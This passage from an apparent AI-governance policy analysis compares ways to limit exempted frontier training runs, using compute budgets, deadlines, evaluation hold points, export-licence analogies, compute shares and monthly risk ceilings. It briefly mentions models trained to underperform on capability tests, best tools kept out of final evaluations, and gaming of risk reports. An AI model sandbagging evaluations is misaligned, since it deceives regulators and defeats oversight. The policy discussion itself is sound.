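Under the second rule, the same developer could train for the full 180 days and use 1.56×10²⁶ FLOP, or 3.1×10²⁶ if it doubled its chips. It could also stop at 9.9×10²⁵ FLOP and keep its permission for years, because it would never use up the budget.

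A drafter could easily confuse the two rules, because both can join the limits with "and". If a developer may train "while it has used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and fewer than 180 days have passed", its permission ends at the earlier limit. If permission ends "when it has used 10²⁶ FLOP and 180 days have passed", it lasts until the later one. "Whichever comes first" is safer wording for the earlier limit.

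### Export licences

American arms export licences use almost the same words. Under the eCFR's *Duration, renewal, and disposition of licenses*, a licence expires after four years or when the company has shipped the authorised quantity or value, whichever occurs first. If a company licensed to export 1,000 night-vision sights ships them all in the first year, its licence expires then. If it has shipped only 600 after four years, it must apply again, and the new application may list only the remaining 400. An AI regulator could similarly limit a renewal to the unused part of the compute budget.

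Export licences for goods with both civilian and military uses fall under separate rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*. They generally last four years, and a licence for physical goods also states a quantity and a dollar value. The exporter must stop once it has shipped the full quantity, but until then the total value may normally exceed the stated figure by up to 10%. An exemption could similarly allow a few days' grace on the date but none on compute.

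Licences for software and technology have no such quantity limit, presumably because a buyer can copy a file any number of times. A trained model is also a file, so although an exemption can limit the compute used to train it, a limit on copies would do little to contain it afterwards.

Exporters can ask to extend a licence that is still valid, for instance if an emergency prevents shipment. The bureau decides case by case and won't change the parties or destination countries when it extends a licence. An AI regulator could likewise extend the date without changing the compute budget. The bureau can also revoke a licence without notice, and a false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue.

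The comparison has one important weakness. An exporter that has shipped 600 sights has completed 60% of its sale, but a developer that has used 60% of its compute has no finished model, so the developer will press much harder for an extension.

### The same six events

The table shows how the three exemptions respond to six events, taken one at a time, assuming a hold point whenever a permission runs out. An exemption ends at the right point if training stops when the model reaches about the size and capability the regulator accepted. Under the evaluation-based exemption, the run stops at 1.6×10²⁵ and 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, normally on days 19 and 74.

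| Event | 120 days | 10²⁶ FLOP | Up to the next evaluation | What the developer is tempted to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips double on day 1 | Too late, at 2.07×10²⁶ FLOP | Right, on day 58 | Right, with stops on days 9 and 37 | Buy more chips if only a date limits the run |
| Algorithms improve threefold before training starts | Too late | Too late, since the budget is worth 3×10²⁶ FLOP | First stop too late, later intervals about right | Delay the start |
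| The run stops for 60 days | Too early, at 5.2×10²⁵ FLOP | Right size, on day 176 | Right, but up to 60 days later | Avoid safety stops under a date; improve its methods during them under the others |
| Capability jumps on day 30 | 90 days too late | 86 days too late | 44 days too late | Avoid testing between evaluations |
| The regulator is 60 days late | Too early if the run needs an extension | Too early if the run needs an extension | Too early, with 60 extra days idle | Claim that the old permission continues |
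| Better tools strengthen the finished model | Too late | Too late | Too late | Keep its best tools out of the final tests |

When the number of chips doubles, a compute budget and compute-based evaluations still apply at the right stage of training. But the gap between the two evaluations shrinks from 56 days to 28, and testers who expected to start on day 74 have to be ready on day 37, so the exemption should require advance notice of any increase in the cluster's size. If the regulator had scheduled evaluations every 30 days, the developer would do twice as much training between them.

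If better algorithms make training three times as efficient, the snapshot at 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP is about as capable as one at 4.8×10²⁵ would have been before, so the first evaluation comes late. The next evaluation still comes after a fourfold increase in compute, and the model should improve between the two by roughly as much as the regulator expected. A date or a fixed budget has no such correction. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update compute thresholds over time and use other measures alongside them.

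Better algorithms also make it easier to train in secret. About 8,300 chips could now train an equally capable model in 116 days, drawing roughly 8 megawatts, too little for satellites to find the site reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before other parts of enforcement. A developer refused an exemption could then more easily train without one.

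Ordinary breakdowns are unlikely to stop a run for two months. Google's *We terminated a TPU mid-training and it recovered in seconds* reports a test in which engineers deliberately made part of a training job fail, and training resumed in under two minutes. A long stop is more likely to follow a power failure, a court order or a decision to improve safety. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. A developer with a 120-day exemption couldn't pause for that long and still finish its run in time.

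Neither a compute budget nor an evaluation schedule penalises a developer for stopping a training run, but the developer's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland (2026) calls the result a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. The unused improvements could produce a sudden burst of progress when training resumes, and rivals could steal them before then. UA.News reports that Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during its training delay, and that this research will recover some but not all of the lost time. The regulator could limit such gains by requiring approval for any change of method when the run restarts.

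Under the evaluation schedule, a capability jump on day 30 goes unnoticed until day 74 unless monitoring finds it first. The schedule would miss a jump on day 80 entirely if the run ended as planned, because the next evaluation comes when compute quadruples again, at 2.56×10²⁶ FLOP, far beyond the planned end. Without a separate compute limit, the approval given on day 74 would let the developer keep training until that evaluation.

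If monitoring finds a jump in capability between evaluations, the regulator has to revoke the exemption to stop the run. The US *Administrative Procedure Act* requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to comply before it revokes a licence, unless the violation is wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A pause law should state that a dangerous capability qualifies for an exception.

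If the regulator is late, a hold point leaves the chips idle. But if the act's rule on timely renewals extended a compute budget, a 60-day delay would let the developer use another 5.2×10²⁵ FLOP, exceeding the approved amount by half.

The NRC's version of the rule, in the eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application*, generally requires the holder to apply at least 30 days before expiry. A compute budget has no fixed expiry date, so the law could instead require an application when 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP remain. That would give the regulator 30 days at the original speed, but only 15 if the developer has doubled its chips.

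None of the exemptions can respond when better tools strengthen a finished model, because training is already over. New software can improve the model's performance without changing its weights, as with GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. The law needs a separate duty to retest the model after a major change in its tools, and that duty should continue even if the government later raises the pause's compute threshold. Export law would be a poor guide here, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's licence conditions generally lapse once the goods no longer need a licence.

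### A combined term for the hypothetical run

A combined term could read:

> The developer may train this model until the run has used 10²⁶ FLOP or 180 days have passed since the grant, whichever comes first. Training must stop for evaluation at 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP, at 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP and at the end of pretraining, and may resume only with the regulator's written approval. Days spent waiting for that approval do not count towards the 180.

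The larger compute figure is four times the smaller, and the third stop comes before post-training. If pretraining takes 8×10²⁵ FLOP, it ends on training day 93. With three week-long stops, the run finishes on calendar day 137, after using 116 of its 180 training days.

The time limit starts when the exemption is granted, so that the developer can't save the exemption until algorithms improve. The developer can wait at most 64 days and still finish. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that wait would increase the budget's effective compute by about 21%. If it grows sixtyfold each year, the top of Barnett's range, the wait would roughly double the budget's effective compute.

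| Event | Result under the combined term | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips double on day 1 | The budget ends the run after 58 days of training | Testers have half as long to prepare |
| Algorithms improve threefold before training starts | The first evaluation shows an unexpectedly capable model, and the regulator can refuse to continue | The model has already had the equivalent of 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP |
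| The run stops for 60 days | The developer finishes with four days to spare | A stop of more than 64 days needs a new application |
| Capability jumps on day 30 | Testers can find the change at the next evaluation | Training continues for 44 days first |
| The regulator is 60 days late | The developer keeps its remaining days | Idle chips cost about $72 million at the assumed price |
| Better tools strengthen the finished model | None, because the term has ended | The model needs retesting under a separate rule |

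The combination works best when the limits make up for each other's weaknesses. The compute budget prevents extra chips from producing a larger model, and the date prevents a long wait for better algorithms. The combination does little about capability jumps, because only testing or monitoring can detect them. Another stop at 3.2×10²⁵ FLOP, on training day 37, would cut the delay in detecting a jump on day 30 from 44 days to seven, but would add another week-long hold.

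The regulator might prefer to reduce the budget rather than refuse outright. After a threefold improvement in algorithms, 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to reach the capability the regulator originally accepted. The run has used 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP by the first evaluation, so the smaller budget would leave 20 more days of training. The developer could reasonably dispute the estimate behind that cut, so the exemption should state in advance what evidence would justify a smaller budget.

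A developer could also abuse a stopped clock by sending the testers incomplete information and improving its algorithms while it waited. The regulator should count any time the developer takes to supply missing information towards the 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security already separates delays caused by applicants from its own. It must decide a licence application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days, but it can exclude time the applicant spends answering questions.

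If another agency gives the bureau no properly supported recommendation within 30 days, the bureau treats that agency as having no objection, but still has to make its own decision. An AI regulator that consulted several departments could use the same rule at a hold point, so that one department's failure to respond would neither block the run nor approve it by default.

Even with such rules, the combined term gives the regulator much more work than a date would. The regulator has to count compute, track the days when the clock is stopped, and test the model several times. Each run needs five decisions in about 20 weeks, including the original grant and a final evaluation before anyone uses the model. With five exempted developers, the regulator would have to make a decision every five or six days on average, and several could fall in the same week.

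### Shares of compute and a monthly limit on risk

Exemptions that combine limits still control only one training run at a time. In August, AI Futures Project proposed rules for a developer's whole operations. The simplest is a temporary pause, perhaps imposed by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The other options are minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, the nine-month lag on using new models for research, and a ceiling on estimated risk. The group would start with the easiest rules and move to harder ones, using either the minimum shares or the lag.

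Its example shares are 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. If the developer in the hypothetical run had only its 25,000 chips, it could train with 1,250 of them, and the run would take about 2,315 days, or more than six years. A company with 500,000 such chips could still finish the run in 116 days.

A share therefore works like a rate cap, except that doubling the company's chips also doubles the compute it may use for training. A two-month stop or a late regulator causes no difficulty, because the company needs no new approval to continue. But better algorithms let it achieve more with each permitted operation. AI Futures Project would adjust the shares as tests showed how fast capabilities were rising. Companies might respond by training models to underperform on those tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably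 detect this.

Auditors would also have trouble separating safety research from work that makes models more capable. AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results from their safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then bear the full expense but share the benefit with its competitors. The customer share has a loophole too, because an outside firm could use a developer's model to generate training data and sell it back to the developer. The group would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

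The effect of reserving compute for safety also depends on where that compute comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that can take it either from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them. In Gan's baseline, safety research done early, using compute taken from customers, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures depend on assumptions about how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. But the model shows that a safety share alone needn't slow training. In AI Futures Project's plan, most of the slowdown comes from reserving 70% of compute for customers.

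A newer version of the plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), sets a single cap on capability research. With the paper's example cap of 15% of compute, the hypothetical developer could train with 3,750 chips and finish in about 772 days. Companies would log every job and publish how they divided their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. Work that improves both safety and capability would count towards the cap. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough and would use it to prepare a more durable policy.

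IFP, an American think tank, would give companies an incentive to move compute to customers, new applications or other approved uses, but only after automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk. This resembles a hold point because a measurement triggers the restriction, but companies could keep using their chips for other work.

AI Futures Project's monthly risk limit addresses the danger most directly. Its 1% ceiling is roughly what it thinks each of three companies could incur every month while keeping the total risk of an AI takeover near 40%. A monthly limit is a rate, so the total still depends on how long it lasts. If every company's monthly risk is independent,

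**total risk = 1 − (1 − monthly risk)ᴺ**

where *N* is the number of companies multiplied by the number of months. Three companies at the 1% ceiling for 17 months give *N* = 51 and a total risk of about 40%. For one company, the ceiling allows about 3.8% over the 116-day run and 5.8% over 180 days. A risk limit therefore also needs a date or a fixed total, or the risk it permits will keep accumulating.

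AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk limit the best of its options because slowing progress makes AI safer only indirectly. Under such a limit, a company could earn permission to continue by using safer methods or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. Holding compute shares constant would instead add most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would prefer that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research.

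This approach depends more on judgement, which companies can pressure and governments can abuse, whereas compute rules apply to all leading companies alike. The group also thinks corruption would be easier to catch under compute rules, because an auditor can check whether a company exceeded its share. thezvi doubts that anyone can write risk-report requirements that a determined developer would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping another as its own policy.

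Small errors in judgement could also have large effects. If assessors consistently put the risk at half its true level, a total risk that looked like 40% would be about 64%.

A regulator could reduce this danger by keeping the 10²⁶ FLOP limit fixed and using the risk estimate to decide at each hold point whether the hypothetical run may continue. Assessors who gave in to pressure could then approve the rest of the planned run, but not a larger one.
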